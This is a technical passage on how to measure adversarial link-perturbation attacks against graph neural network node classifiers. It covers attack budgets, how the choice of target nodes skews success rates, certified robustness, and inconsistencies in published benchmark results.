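With $\gamma = 0.2$, the confident paper with two links needs four insertions instead of three, and the one with twenty links needs 27 instead of 17. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea on Cora and Citeseer in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*. As they raised the required probability overshoot from 0 to 0.2, retrained models classified fewer targets correctly, and the attack needed more links.

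### Which node properties predict a flip

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack*, looked for properties that identify weak nodes before an attack, because they wanted a global attack to spend its budget on such nodes. They attacked a GCN with PGD, a global attack that uses gradients, and sorted the correctly classified nodes into those that the attack flipped and those that kept their class. They then tried to predict the outcome from five properties of each node:

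- its classification margin;
- its degree;
- its PageRank, which is the share of time that a random walker on the graph would spend at the node;
- its eigenvector centrality, which is high for nodes with well-connected neighbours;
- its clustering coefficient, the share of its pairs of neighbours that link to each other.

Zhu and colleagues scored the importance of each property with a decision tree, analysis of variance and mutual information. Margin and degree scored highest in most cases. The researchers also trained a classifier on each pair of properties, using 66 per cent of the nodes for training and the rest for validation. Margin and degree together gave the best predictions in most cases.

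This agrees with the averaging model, but a node may keep its class simply because PGD used none of its budget on it. Which nodes flip therefore depends partly on which nodes PGD tends to attack. Degree and PageRank also tend to rise together, so their importance is hard to separate. Zhu and colleagues compared margin and degree as separate properties, whereas the averaging model implies that their product, $(d+1)m$, should predict the outcome better than either. Calculating this product from the surrogate's logits takes almost no compute.

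A more direct test is to count the changes each node needs. Zhang and colleagues built an attack, MiBTack, that searches for the smallest set of link changes that flips a given target. It raises its budget when an attempt fails and lowers it when one succeeds, until it settles on a small number of changes. They ran it on 250 random test nodes per dataset, with full access to a fixed GCN, and it flipped every target.

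| Dataset | Links changed for 250 targets | Average per target |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 330 | 1.3 |
| PubMed | 348 | 1.4 |
| Citeseer | 444 | 1.8 |
| PolBlogs | 1,961 | 7.8 |

PolBlogs has about 27 links per node and PubMed about 4.5. If the two datasets had the same ratio of $m$ to $g$, the averaging model would predict that PolBlogs needs about 5.2 times as many changes per target. The measured ratio is 5.6. The close match is probably partly coincidence, since the datasets also differ in their features and number of classes, but it suggests that degree explains much of the difference.

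Within Cora and Citeseer, the number of changes also rose with the target's degree. But many nodes were well below the trend line and flipped when the number of changed links was less than half their degree. In the averaging model, these are nodes whose $m$ is less than about half of $g$.

Zhang and colleagues then sorted the nodes by the number of changes needed and divided them into ten equal groups. The GCN's accuracy and average confidence (the probability of the predicted class) both increased from the weakest group, which needed the fewest changes, to the strongest. The GCN was overconfident about the weakest nodes and underconfident about most of the others. Since accuracy varied between the groups, the sample evidently included some nodes that the GCN already misclassified, which needed no changes. The averages for correctly classified nodes must therefore be somewhat higher than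 those in the table.

MiBTack's totals are upper limits, because a better search might flip some targets with fewer links. On Citeseer, one of the greedy attacks that Zhang and colleagues ran for comparison needed 438 links, six fewer than MiBTack. On Cora, the two best greedy attacks needed 357 and 384 links, while MiBTack needed 330. Part of MiBTack's advantage on Cora came from trying one step towards every wrong class before choosing a direction, as it needed 364 links without these trials.

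The number of changes also depends on the victim model, so the same node can be easy to flip on one model and hard on another. Attacks on APPNP, a network that mixes each node's original features back in as it averages over neighbours, needed 507 changes for the 250 Cora targets and 5,494 on PolBlogs.

When a node has few links, it may be unclear whether a changed prediction is an error. If an attacker links a paper that had two neighbours to three papers on another topic, most of its neighbours are then on that topic. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) examined this problem on synthetic graphs, where the process that generates the graph determines each node's most probable class. In one setting, each target was linked to nodes of the other class, with two more links added than the target originally had. This changed the most probable class for 99.4 per cent of targets,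 and a classifier that kept its old prediction for those targets would be wrong. Real citation networks have no such known process, but the result is a reason for caution when an attack makes more changes than the target had original links.

### How the choice of training nodes changes the number

Nettack studies usually draw the training nodes at random. Miller, Çamurcu and colleagues (2020), in *Topological Effects on Attacks Against Vertex Classification*, noticed that a GCN was more often right about test nodes with many neighbours in the training set. They tested whether a different choice of training nodes would also make the model harder to attack, and compared random selection with two methods:

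- StratDegree takes the 10 per cent of nodes with the highest degree in each class.
- GreedyCover repeatedly adds the node with the most neighbours that still lack a link to the training set. When no such neighbours remain, it looks for neighbours with only one such link, and so on until it has chosen 10 per cent of the nodes.

Miller and colleagues chose forty targets by the Nettack rule, made up to 50 changes per target and retrained the GCN on the altered graph. After each change they looked at the distribution of margins across the targets. The budget needed for a 50 per cent success rate, for example, is the number of changes at which the median margin falls to zero. They interpolated between whole numbers of changes and averaged over five trials. The table gives their results for influencer attacks on the links around randomly chosen targets.

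| Dataset | Success rate | Random 10% | Random 30% | StratDegree | GreedyCover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 20% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Citeseer | 50% | 3.4 | 6.7 | 10.9 | 8.7 |
| Citeseer | 80% | 12.5 | 14.9 | 41.0 | 27.9 |
| Cora | 20% | 2.0 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Cora | 50% | 5.2 | 8.5 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| Cora | 80% | 13.8 | 21.5 | 29.3 | 17.0 |

The two methods at least doubled the required budget in eight of the twelve comparisons with a random 10 per cent. The smallest gain, for GreedyCover on Cora at 80 per cent, is within the range of the standard errors.

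Having more training neighbours doesn't fully explain the gains. On Citeseer, the average target had 0.80 neighbours in the training set under StratDegree, 0.85 under GreedyCover and 0.87 with a random training set of 25 per cent. Reaching 80 per cent success required a budget of 41.0 changes under StratDegree and 27.9 under GreedyCover, but only 17.8 with the random set.

The number of changes needed to flip a target depends on its starting margin and on how much each change reduces that margin, so a model with smaller margins can need more changes. On PubMed, both methods made the GCN's clean margins smaller, but Nettack then reduced them more slowly. On Cora, ten changes to the low-margin targets under random selection lowered the margin as much as about twenty under the other methods. The high-margin targets on Cora were an exception, because random selection gave them such large margins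 that they remained harder to flip even though their margins fell faster.

StratDegree also changes which nodes can become targets. It puts the best-connected nodes in the training set rather than the test set, so the remaining targets have lower degrees on average. This should make them easier to flip in a direct attack. An influencer attack could become easier or harder, since the attacker also has fewer neighbours through which to reach each target.

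The gains did not extend to every setting:

- Against direct attacks on Cora, the margin fell about as fast as it did with random selection, and on Citeseer the new methods made little difference.
- When Nettack changed only keywords, random selection was often just as robust.
- On PolBlogs, fifty changes were usually too few for a flip, so Miller and colleagues counted an attack as a success once the true class was less than 1.5 times as probable as the other. By that measure, the budget for a 50 per cent success rate was 42 changes with random selection, 0.7 with StratDegree and at least 50 with GreedyCover.
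- The new methods did not help a GCN that already used a low-rank approximation of the graph as a defence.

Accuracy also fell somewhat. On PolBlogs, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, dropped from 0.952 to 0.939 with StratDegree and to 0.911 with GreedyCover.

### Worst-case margins and certified numbers of changes

An attack can show that a certain number of changes is enough to flip a node, but its failure doesn't show that the number is too small, because a better attack might succeed. For such a proof, Bojchevski and Günnemann compute a worst-case margin:

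$$m^*_v = \min_{\tilde{G}}\, M_v(\tilde{G})$$

The worst-case margin is the node's smallest margin across every graph $\tilde{G}$ that an attacker could produce within the permitted changes. If it is positive, no permitted attack can change the node's predicted class.

Bojchevski and Günnemann's method applies to models in which a node's logits are a weighted average of the logits of all nodes, with weights from a form of PageRank that starts at that node. The margin is then linear in these weights. If the attacker has a separate limit on changes at each node, the method finds the exact minimum margin, so a negative value means a successful attack exists. Adding a limit for the whole graph makes the exact problem NP-hard, so they compute a lower bound instead. They let the limit for each node grow with its degree, reasoning that high-degree nodes tend to be more robust.

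They also found that nodes had higher worst-case margins when more of the nodes within two steps belonged to their own class. The averaging model may explain this, since neighbours from other classes usually have negative gaps and so lower $m$ before the attack begins. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) reports the same correlation for attacks that change only features. In that setting, however, nodes of medium degree appeared to be the most robust. This may be because a node with many neighbours can also be attacked through the features of all of them.

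For some classifiers, the margin directly determines how many changes a prediction is guaranteed to withstand. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) splits the graph into subgraphs and has a classifier for each one vote on the target's class. A changed vote can move from the leading class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. A prediction that leads by 60 votes to 39 is therefore guaranteed to withstand ten changes. The target's degree does not enter this calculation, because a false link can change only one vote however many links the target has.

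*Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2020) derives a similar guarantee for a classifier that takes the most common prediction over many randomly altered copies of the graph. The number of changes the guarantee covers depends on the probabilities of the two most likely classes across these copies and on the amount of random noise.

Newer methods can determine exactly whether a given budget is enough to flip a target in ordinary graph networks. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, represent each link the attacker may change with a yes-or-no variable and write the network's calculations as constraints. A solver then searches for a combination of changes within the budget that flips the target, and if none exists, the prediction is safe at that budget. Their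 method is the first of this kind to cover networks that average over neighbours. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) addresses the same question by treating the links that may change as unknown and computing upper and lower bounds on each node's features, layer by layer.

An evaluator can combine such a proof with an attack to find exactly how many changes a target needs. If a verifier rules out every attack with two changes and Nettack succeeds with three, the target needs three, provided that both use the same fixed victim model and allow the same kinds of change.

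## Setting the budget and counting successes

After selecting the targets, an evaluator must decide how many changes the attack may make to each one and what counts as a success. In their transfer experiments, which tested the planned changes on models other than the surrogate, Zügner and colleagues set the budget to the target's degree plus two because well-connected nodes are harder to attack. Ngo and colleagues gave every target the same budget and repeated the test for each budget from one to five changes.

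### Degree plus two or a fixed number

In the averaging model, a target flips once the number of insertions exceeds $(d+1)m/g$. If $m$ is no greater than $g$, this threshold is at most $d+1$, so $d+2$ insertions flip the target whatever its degree. The new neighbours then outnumber the target and its original neighbours by one, and each contributes at least as much towards the wrong class as those nodes contribute, on average, towards the right class.

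The condition usually holds because an attacker on Cora can choose from thousands of papers, and some will belong to another class about as clearly as the target belongs to its own.

A fixed budget of $\Delta$ changes flips a target only if $m/g$ is below $\Delta/(d+1)$, a threshold that shrinks as the degree $d$ grows. The table gives this threshold.

| Budget | Degree 1 | Degree 3 | Degree 10 | Degree 20 | Degree 100 |
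|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 change | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 5 changes | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Degree plus two | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

The four example papers in the previous section needed 3, 17, 1 and 3 insertions. A budget of degree plus two allows 4, 22, 4 and 22, so all four flip. With a fixed budget of five, three flip, and with a budget of one, only the uncertain paper with two links does. If the evaluator had drawn a second uncertain paper with two links instead of the confident paper with twenty, the success rate with a budget of five would rise from 75 to 100 per cent, but the rate with degree plus two would stay at 100 per cent.

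A budget of degree plus two allows about six changes for the average node on Cora and 29 on PolBlogs, far more than the 1.3 and 7.8 changes per target that Zhang and colleagues' MiBTack needed. An attacker who works from a surrogate, against a model that will be retrained, needs more changes than MiBTack did.

With a fixed budget, the results also depend on the budget's size. Ngo and colleagues averaged the results of seven attacks over four undefended models. On citation networks, where linked nodes tend to share a class, the misclassification rate rose from 27.8 per cent with one change to 52.2 per cent with five. On two networks where linked nodes tend to differ in class, it rose from 34.0 to 46.9 per cent. The second kind of network therefore appears easier to attack with a budget of one change but harder with a budget of five.

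The ranking of attacks also changed with the budget. In evasion tests on the citation networks, PR-BCD had the highest rate in four of twelve comparisons at one change, and other attacks led in the remaining eight. With two to five changes, Nettack had the highest rate in 36 of 48 comparisons.

The gains can also level off quickly. On OGB-arXiv, SGA made a GCN misclassify 37, 49, 56, 57 and 59 per cent of the targets as the budget rose from one to five changes. The last two changes added less than three percentage points, so many of the remaining targets probably need far more than five changes.

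The choice between the rules depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If every false link takes the attacker about the same effort, a fixed budget compares nodes at equal effort. A budget of degree plus two tests whether a prediction survives when the attacker can make more changes than the target has links, which is 102 changes for a node with 100 links.

### Nettack's results with degree plus two

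The table shows the share of targets that a GCN still classified correctly after retraining on the altered graph, as Zügner and colleagues reported it in 2018. Each attack had a budget of the target's degree plus two.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean graph) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gradient attack, direct | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
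| Random links to other classes | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack, influencer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

After the direct attack on Cora, the GCN correctly classified about 1 per cent of the targets, an average of 0.4 out of forty. Even if all of these had been in the high-margin group, the GCN would have misclassified 96 per cent of that group. A different mix of the three groups could therefore have changed the reported rate by only a few percentage points.

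The choice of targets could matter much more for the influencer attack, which left about 13 of the forty Cora targets misclassified. If those included all ten low-margin targets, only about 11 per cent of the other thirty were misclassified.

Linking the target to random nodes from other classes shows how much of the damage comes from the budget alone. This baseline reduced the share of correct predictions on PolBlogs to 0.36, lower than the gradient attack did. On Cora it reduced the share only to 0.61, so most of Nettack's effect there came from its choice of links and keywords.

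Zügner and colleagues also split the results by degree. The budget column follows from their rule.

| Degree of target | Budget | Correct on clean graph | Correct after Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 to 7 | 0.878 | 0.003 |
| 6 to 10 | 8 to 12 | 0.823 | 0.009 |
| 11 to 20 | 13 to 22 | 1.000 | 0.014 |
| 21 to 100 | 23 to 102 | 1.000 | 0.036 |
| 100 or more | 102 or more | 1.000 | 0.050 |

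The share of nodes still classified correctly is about seventeen times as high in the last row as in the first, but it never exceeds 5 per cent. The averaging model suggests why a small difference remains. An attack must overshoot the boundary by 0.2 to still work after retraining. For the confident paper with two links, that takes four insertions, which is the full budget. For the confident paper with twenty links, it takes 27, but the budget is 22.

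High-degree nodes look easy to attack in this table only because their budgets are large. Ngo and colleagues found misclassification rates of just 5 to 28 per cent for such nodes when budgets were fixed.

### Why each target needs its own clean baseline

The GCN got only 90 per cent of the Cora targets right before any attack because Zügner and colleagues had screened them on the surrogate. The influencer attack's success rate on Cora therefore depends on how an evaluator treats the other 10 per cent:

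- The misclassification rate after the attack is 33 per cent.
- The increase over the clean graph is 23 percentage points.
- The share of initially correct targets that flipped is between 26 and 37 per cent.

The last figure is a range because the attack may have corrected some predictions. It made 23 of every 90 correct predictions wrong if it corrected none of the wrong ones, and 33 of every 90 if it corrected all of them. Finding the exact number requires a record of each target's prediction before and after the attack.

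In the 2018 paper's PolBlogs results, DeepWalk classified 63% of the targets correctly on the clean graph and 91% after the influencer attack. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the attack made DeepWalk much more accurate, which a reader could not tell without the clean-graph baseline.

The 0.63 listed in the 2018 table as DeepWalk's accuracy on clean PolBlogs is almost certainly a misprint. Zügner and colleagues' conference poster lists 0.92 for DeepWalk and 0.63 for Column Network, the reverse of the table. The slides of their 2018 talk list 83.8 per cent for DeepWalk on clean Cora, which matches the 0.84 that the paper lists under Column Network. The published errata correct a sign in one equation but not this row. The clean figures for the two models therefore need to be exchanged on PolBlogs, Cora and Citeseer. With that correction, the attack barely changed DeepWalk's accuracy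 on PolBlogs, which went from 0.92 to 0.91, and Column Network, not DeepWalk, misclassified 37 per cent of the clean PolBlogs targets.

Even the corrected figure for Column Network is uncertain. In a 2019 summary of the work, Zügner and colleagues give its clean accuracy on PolBlogs as 0.82. Its accuracy after the influencer attack is 0.62 in both versions, so the attack lowered it by either one percentage point or twenty, depending on which clean accuracy is correct.

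Even an accurate average does not show how many individual predictions changed. If a victim model classifies 25 of 40 targets correctly both before and after an attack, the attack may have had no effect, or it may have flipped 10 correct predictions while 10 wrong ones became correct. Retraining makes changes in both directions likely for targets near the decision boundary.

The 2019 summary describes counting successes target by target. Zügner and colleagues retrained each victim model ten times on each altered graph and counted an attack as successful if the victim misclassified the target more often, on average, than when trained on the original graph. The example below applies this rule to five invented targets, with ten training runs before the attack and ten after.

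| Target | Wrong in clean runs | Wrong after attack | Wrong more often? | From mostly right to mostly wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0 | 4 | Yes | No |
| C | 3 | 4 | Yes | No |
| D | 9 | 9 | No | No |
| E | 8 | 2 | No | No |

The misclassification rate over all runs rises from 40 per cent before the attack to 58 per cent after it. By the "more often" rule, the attack succeeds on three of the five targets. If success means turning a mostly right prediction into a mostly wrong one, the attack succeeds on only one target, A, out of the three that were mostly classified correctly before it.

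The "more often" rule can count noise as success. Suppose a victim misclassifies a target in 30 per cent of runs whether or not anyone attacks the graph. With ten clean runs and ten attacked runs, the attacked runs contain more errors about 40 per cent of the time. An evaluator can reduce this problem by using more runs, requiring a minimum increase, or starting each pair of clean and attacked runs from the same random weights.

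Ngo and colleagues avoid the problem under evasion by screening targets on the victim itself, but under poisoning a retrained victim might misclassify some of those targets even without an attack. Their printed pseudocode also reverses the score, giving a target 1 if the victim still classifies it correctly, whereas the reported results are misclassification rates.

### Binary success, final margin and number of changes

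A success rate records only whether each attack succeeded, which is what the attacker mainly cares about. It is easy to compare across models because it doesn't depend on how a model scales its scores. But it treats a margin of −0.01 the same as one of −0.9, and it can't distinguish between attacks that flip nearly every target. On Cora, the GCN's accuracy after the direct attacks was 0.01 for Nettack and 0.03 for the gradient attack, although Nettack may have pushed the targets much further past the decision boundary.

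The final margin records that distance. Zügner and colleagues plotted the margin of every target, so readers can see how many fell below zero and how far. But an average margin can mislead. If one attack leaves two targets at −0.05 each and another leaves them at −0.9 and 0.2, the second has the lower average but flipped only one target. Margins in logits make this worse because they have no lower limit, so a few extreme targets can dominate the average.

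Margins can also show differences that don't appear in a success rate. In Miller and colleagues' comparison of training sets, some targets flipped after about the same number of changes under every method, but margins usually fell more slowly under StratDegree and GreedyCover, so the wrong classes had much lower probabilities. That matters to a defender who has a person check uncertain predictions.

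The number of changes needed to flip each target is the most informative of the three measures. If the evaluator also knows each target's degree, they can calculate the success rate under either budget rule by counting the targets that needed at most five changes, or at most their degree plus two. For the four example papers, the success rates are 25, 75 and 100 per cent with budgets of one, five and degree plus two.

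A single run of Nettack at the largest budget also covers the smaller ones, because it adds one change at a time and its plan for five changes is the first half of its plan for ten. An attack that optimises all its changes together may choose a different set for each budget, in which case the evaluator has to run it again for each one. Poisoning also requires retraining the model. Testing forty targets after each of 50 changes, with ten retrainings each time, requires training 20,000 models per split, compared with 400 for a single budget. If margins fall steadily, the evaluator can avoid most of this training by halving the range of possible budgets at each step, which takes about six tests per target instead of 50.

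Some targets do not flip within the limit. Miller and colleagues stopped at 50 changes, and when an attack had not reached a given level of success by then, they recorded that level as requiring 51. The true number could be 52 or 500, so an average that includes such values is only a lower bound. For example, if three targets need 1, 3 and 3 changes and a fourth does not flip within either limit, the mean is 14.5 with a limit of 50 and 27 with a limit of 100. The median is 3 in both cases. An evaluator can therefore report the median, along with the limit and the share of targets that did not flip.

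### When the changes may alter the true class

All of these measures assume that the target's true class stays the same. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* challenges this assumption for the budgets that most studies use. A person can see that a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but can't easily check whether a change to a graph has altered a node's true class.

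To measure the problem, Gosch, Sturm, Geisler and Günnemann generated synthetic graphs of 1,000 nodes in two classes, with a link probability of 0.63 per cent within a class and 0.15 per cent between classes. These values give each node about as many same-class and different-class links as a node in Cora has. They drew each node's features from a normal distribution centred on its class mean, and varied the distance $K$ between the two means, measured in standard deviations.

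They then added one new node at a time, linked it to nodes of the other class, and calculated its most probable class with the Bayes classifier, the best possible classifier for a known generating process. The table gives the share of new nodes whose most probable class changed. The percentages in the headings are the Bayes classifier's accuracy without the links.

| Links added | $K=1$ (68%) | $K=3$ (93%) | $K=5$ (99%) |
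|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| Degree | 55.4% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Degree plus two | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

The link probabilities explain the pattern. Each link to the other class shifts the log-odds of the node's class by ln(0.63/0.15), or about 1.4. The features contribute 0.5 on average in favour of the true class at $K=1$ and 4.5 at $K=3$. Outweighing typical features therefore takes one false link at $K=1$ and about three or four at $K=3$.

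The objection also applies to small fixed budgets, since adding three links changed the most probable class of almost half the nodes at $K=1$. Real data may resemble the $K=1$ case, where using the links raised the Bayes classifier's accuracy by 23 percentage points. The graph improves a two-layer network's accuracy on Cora by about as much, though Cora has seven classes and the comparison is loose.

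Nettack's limit on changes to the degree distribution does not solve the problem either. Gosch and colleagues point out that repeatedly swapping the ends of two links could rewire a whole graph without changing any node's degree.

They therefore count an attacked graph as adversarial only if three conditions hold: the tested classifier agrees with the Bayes classifier on the clean graph, the Bayes classifier keeps its prediction after the attack, and the tested classifier changes its prediction. In the opposite error, which they call over-robustness, the attack changes the most probable class but the tested classifier keeps its old prediction. With a budget equal to the target node's degree and a deliberately weak attack, 30.3 per cent of a GCN's measured robustness at $K=0.5$ was over-robustness, compared with 11.4 per cent under Nettack. Spreading the known labels along the links and combining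 them with the GCN's predictions reduced the 30.3 per cent to 20.9 per cent without lowering accuracy.

They also found many genuinely adversarial graphs within the same budgets, so high success rates are not simply an artefact. Under strong attacks, models ranked in the same order whether or not the researchers accounted for changes of class, although weak attacks could produce a different order. Comparing victim models under a strong attack is therefore safer than relying on the absolute success rate.

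Whether a prediction counts as an error also depends on what the true class means. The Bayes classifier treats every link as if the original process had generated it. But on Cora the label describes a paper's topic, and forging five citations doesn't turn a paper on neural networks into a paper on theory. For such labels, the prediction after the attack is still an error, even if no classifier could have done better on the altered graph. The objection has more force where links partly define the class, as they would for community membership.

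Stopping the attack as soon as the prediction flips removes many of the doubtful cases. Nettack uses its whole budget even if the first change was enough. A target with three links therefore ends up with five changes, which may give it a new most probable class, even though the graph after one change might already have been a clear adversarial example.

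## What changing the target set does to measured success

An overall success rate is an average of the rates in the groups that make up the target set, weighted by each group's share of the targets:

$$R = \sum_g w_g\, r_g$$

Here $r_g$ is the misclassification rate in group $g$, and $w_g$ is the group's share. In the Nettack set, the high-margin and low-margin groups each have weight 1/4, and the random group has weight 1/2.

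Suppose an attack flips every low-margin target, no high-margin target and 40 per cent of the random ones. Its success rate on the Nettack set is then 45 per cent. With the same attack and victim model, replacing the ten high-margin nodes with ten more low-margin ones raises the rate to 70 per cent, while replacing the original ten low-margin nodes with high-margin ones lowers it to 20 per cent.

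### A benchmark with fifty targets

Ngo and colleagues measured the effect of the target set in their 2026 benchmark, which covers six graphs, four undefended victim models and nine defended ones. The benchmark took 453,461 training runs, of which 354,501 were used to choose hyperparameters and 98,960 to measure attacks.

The undefended models are GCN, GraphSAGE, GIN and PNA, which differ in how they combine the features of a node's neighbours. Six of the seven attacks come from earlier papers: Nettack, FGA, PGD, PR-BCD, SGA and GOttack. The seventh, L¹D-RND, is a simple baseline that uses neither gradients nor a surrogate. For each change, it tosses a coin to decide whether to link the target to the best-connected node in a random sample or remove the target's link to a neighbour whose surroundings have large feature values.

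Ngo and colleagues divided the nodes in the same proportions as the Nettack paper and drew fifty targets from the test nodes that the tuned victim classified correctly. They trained and attacked each victim three times on each of five random splits, so the rate at each budget from one to five changes averages 750 attacks. On OGB-arXiv, the attacks required so much computation that the benchmark used only one split, and each rate averages 150 attacks.

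The fifty targets are ten nodes with the highest degree, ten with the lowest degree, ten with the highest margin, ten with the lowest margin and ten random ones, so each group has a weight of 1/5. Compared with the Nettack set, the random group's weight falls from 1/2, and nodes chosen by degree make up 2/5 of the targets.

Adding degree as a criterion for choosing targets lowered the misclassification rate of undefended models by an average of 9.80 percentage points: 6.93 on Cora, 7.51 on Citeseer and 14.97 on PubMed. Replacing tuned victim models with fixed-hyperparameter ones moved the rate up or down by an average of 5.19 points. In these experiments, the choice of targets affected the rate more than tuning the victim models did, a step that many studies skip.

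The benchmark paper's text highlights a drop of about 26 points in PR-BCD's success rate against a GCN on PubMed, at a budget of three changes. The paper's full table lists that drop at a budget of two changes and a 20-point drop at three. The largest drop in the table is 26.9 points, for PGD.

The attacks mostly failed on the ten best-connected nodes. Ngo and colleagues report misclassification rates between 0.05 and 0.28 for this group after poisoning, with no defence in place. They plot the rates for all five groups and describe the low-degree and low-margin groups as vulnerable, but in the text they give figures only for the high-degree group. For attacks that change features instead of links, they report rates of 11.9 per cent for high-degree targets and 94.9 per cent for low-degree targets.

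### Which target set was the comparison?

The fall of 9.80 points is hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about what the fifty-node set replaced. One passage compares degree-based selection with margin-based or random selection, another compares it with random selection alone, and a third refers to leaving out the high-degree nodes. In the instructions for their code, Ngo and colleagues describe degree as an extra, optional criterion, which suggests that the comparison set had the margin and random groups but no groups chosen by degree.

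The published figures suggest that the comparison set has forty nodes. Adding the reported drops back to the main results gives the rates on that set, which are multiples of 1/400 or 1/600. Ten or fifteen runs with forty targets would produce such rates, but runs with fifty targets normally would not. The comparison set is therefore probably the Nettack set.

Some of the results fit this reading well. With one change against a GCN on Cora, Nettack flipped an average of 14.7 of forty targets (36.75 per cent) and 14.8 of fifty (29.6 per cent). The second set has ten fewer random nodes than the first, but adds the ten nodes with the lowest degree and the ten with the highest. The total would stay the same if the lowest-degree nodes flipped about as often as random ones and the highest-degree nodes almost never did.

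The PubMed results are harder to explain. With two changes against a GCN, PR-BCD flipped 62.8 per cent of the forty targets (about 25 nodes) but only 36.5 per cent of the fifty (about 18). Even if it flipped none of the ten highest-degree nodes, it must have flipped about seven fewer of the ten lowest-degree nodes than of the ten random nodes they replaced. But Ngo and colleagues find that low-degree nodes are among the easiest to attack.

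The alternative reading, in which the comparison set is the fifty nodes without the ten of highest degree, cannot be right, because adding ten nodes to a set cannot reduce the number that flip from 25 to 18.

The two PubMed experiments probably differed in something besides the mix of groups, such as the trained models or the way the code drew the random nodes. PubMed contributes about half of the average fall. The average fall on Cora and Citeseer alone is 7.2 points, which is a safer estimate of the effect. However, a few individual results on those graphs are also hard to reconcile with a simple exchange of groups.

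### Success by degree

Ngo and colleagues also report misclassification rates by node degree for Cora and Citeseer, averaged over the four undefended models and three attacks (Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD), with the victim's parameters fixed.

| Degree | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
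| 7 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 9 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 15 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The averaging model predicts this decline for a fixed budget, and the decline agrees with the proof by Fang and colleagues for a one-layer GCN.

These rates show how far an evaluator could move the headline figure through degree alone. Take one target set with equal numbers of Cora papers of degree 1, 2 and 3, and another with equal numbers of degree 8, 9 and 10. The expected success rates are

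$$\frac{0.88+0.84+0.79}{3} \approx 0.84 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.50+0.29+0.31}{3} \approx 0.37$$

With forty targets, that is about 33 successes compared with 15. On Citeseer the two rates are 0.79 and 0.24. Two studies that ran the same attacks on the same models could reach opposite conclusions about whether the models are robust if one used the first target set and the other used the second.

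The rates above degree 8 are unreliable. On Cora they rise from 0.29 at degree 9 to 0.47 at degree 12, and the standard deviation at degree 11 is larger than the rate. Few Cora papers have that many links, so each rate is probably calculated from a handful of nodes.

The table's caption gives no budget, but the rates are unlikely to come from a budget of one change. They are more likely to come from larger budgets or an average over several. At a budget of one, the three attacks flipped about 27 per cent of the fifty Cora targets, or 13 nodes. If the ten lowest-degree targets flipped at a rate of 0.88, they would account for nearly nine of these, leaving four or five successes among the other forty targets, ten of which have the lowest margins of all.

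Margin may also account for part of the difference between two rows. If the rates come from the fifty-node sets, papers of degree 1 are included mainly because of their degree, whereas many of middling degree are included because their margins are unusually high or low. An evaluator can separate the effects of degree and margin by grouping targets by both, though this takes many more than fifty targets.

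*Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (2025) tests a defence, De2GNN, and reports accuracy under attack for all test nodes, for those with at most five links, and for each degree from one to five. Nodes with at most five links were only a little harder to classify than test nodes in general, because they make up most of a citation network and so largely determine its overall accuracy. The breakdown by single degrees showed that De2GNN's advantage over other defences was clearest on nodes with very few links, which a single overall accuracy would not have shown.

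### Whether the order of attacks changes

The attacks lost different numbers of points on the new target set, so the choice of target set also affects comparisons between them. The table below gives results for a GCN with fixed parameters. The first two columns give misclassification rates on Cora with a budget of one change. The last two give each attack's average rank over Cora, Citeseer and PubMed and all five budgets, where 1 is the most successful. The forty-node figures come from subtracting the reported differences.

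| Attack | Rate, forty nodes | Rate, fifty nodes | Average rank, forty nodes | Average rank, fifty nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 43.0% | 32.1% | 2.67 | 2.47 |
| PGD | 41.0% | 29.3% | 3.93 | 4.93 |
| FGA | 39.8% | 27.9% | 2.40 | 3.40 |
| GOttack | 39.5% | 28.5% | 3.20 | 2.87 |
| Nettack | 36.8% | 29.6% | 3.40 | 2.20 |
| SGA | 36.3% | 26.3% | 5.40 | 5.13 |
| L¹D-RND | 16.5% | 13.2% | 7.00 | 7.00 |

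On Cora with one change, Nettack ranks fifth on the forty target nodes and second on the fifty. Over all three graphs and five budgets, FGA has the best average rank on the forty nodes and Nettack the fourth best, but the two swap places on the fifty. FGA also leads on the forty nodes and Nettack on the fifty when the GCN is retrained on the altered graph.

A paper that compared these attacks on a GCN could therefore name either one as the strongest, depending on its targets. But many of the differences are small, so some of the reordering may be noise. On the fifty Cora nodes, the second and fifth attacks differ by only 1.7 percentage points, which is less than the typical variation between runs.

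Attack rankings vary less between target sets for GraphSAGE, GIN and PNA than for the GCN. Nettack has the best average rank against all three on both target sets, under both evasion and poisoning. Across all four models and both settings, changing the target set moved an attack's average rank by 0.4 places, and by a full place or more in seven of 56 cases. Five of those seven cases involved the GCN, which most studies use for their main comparison.

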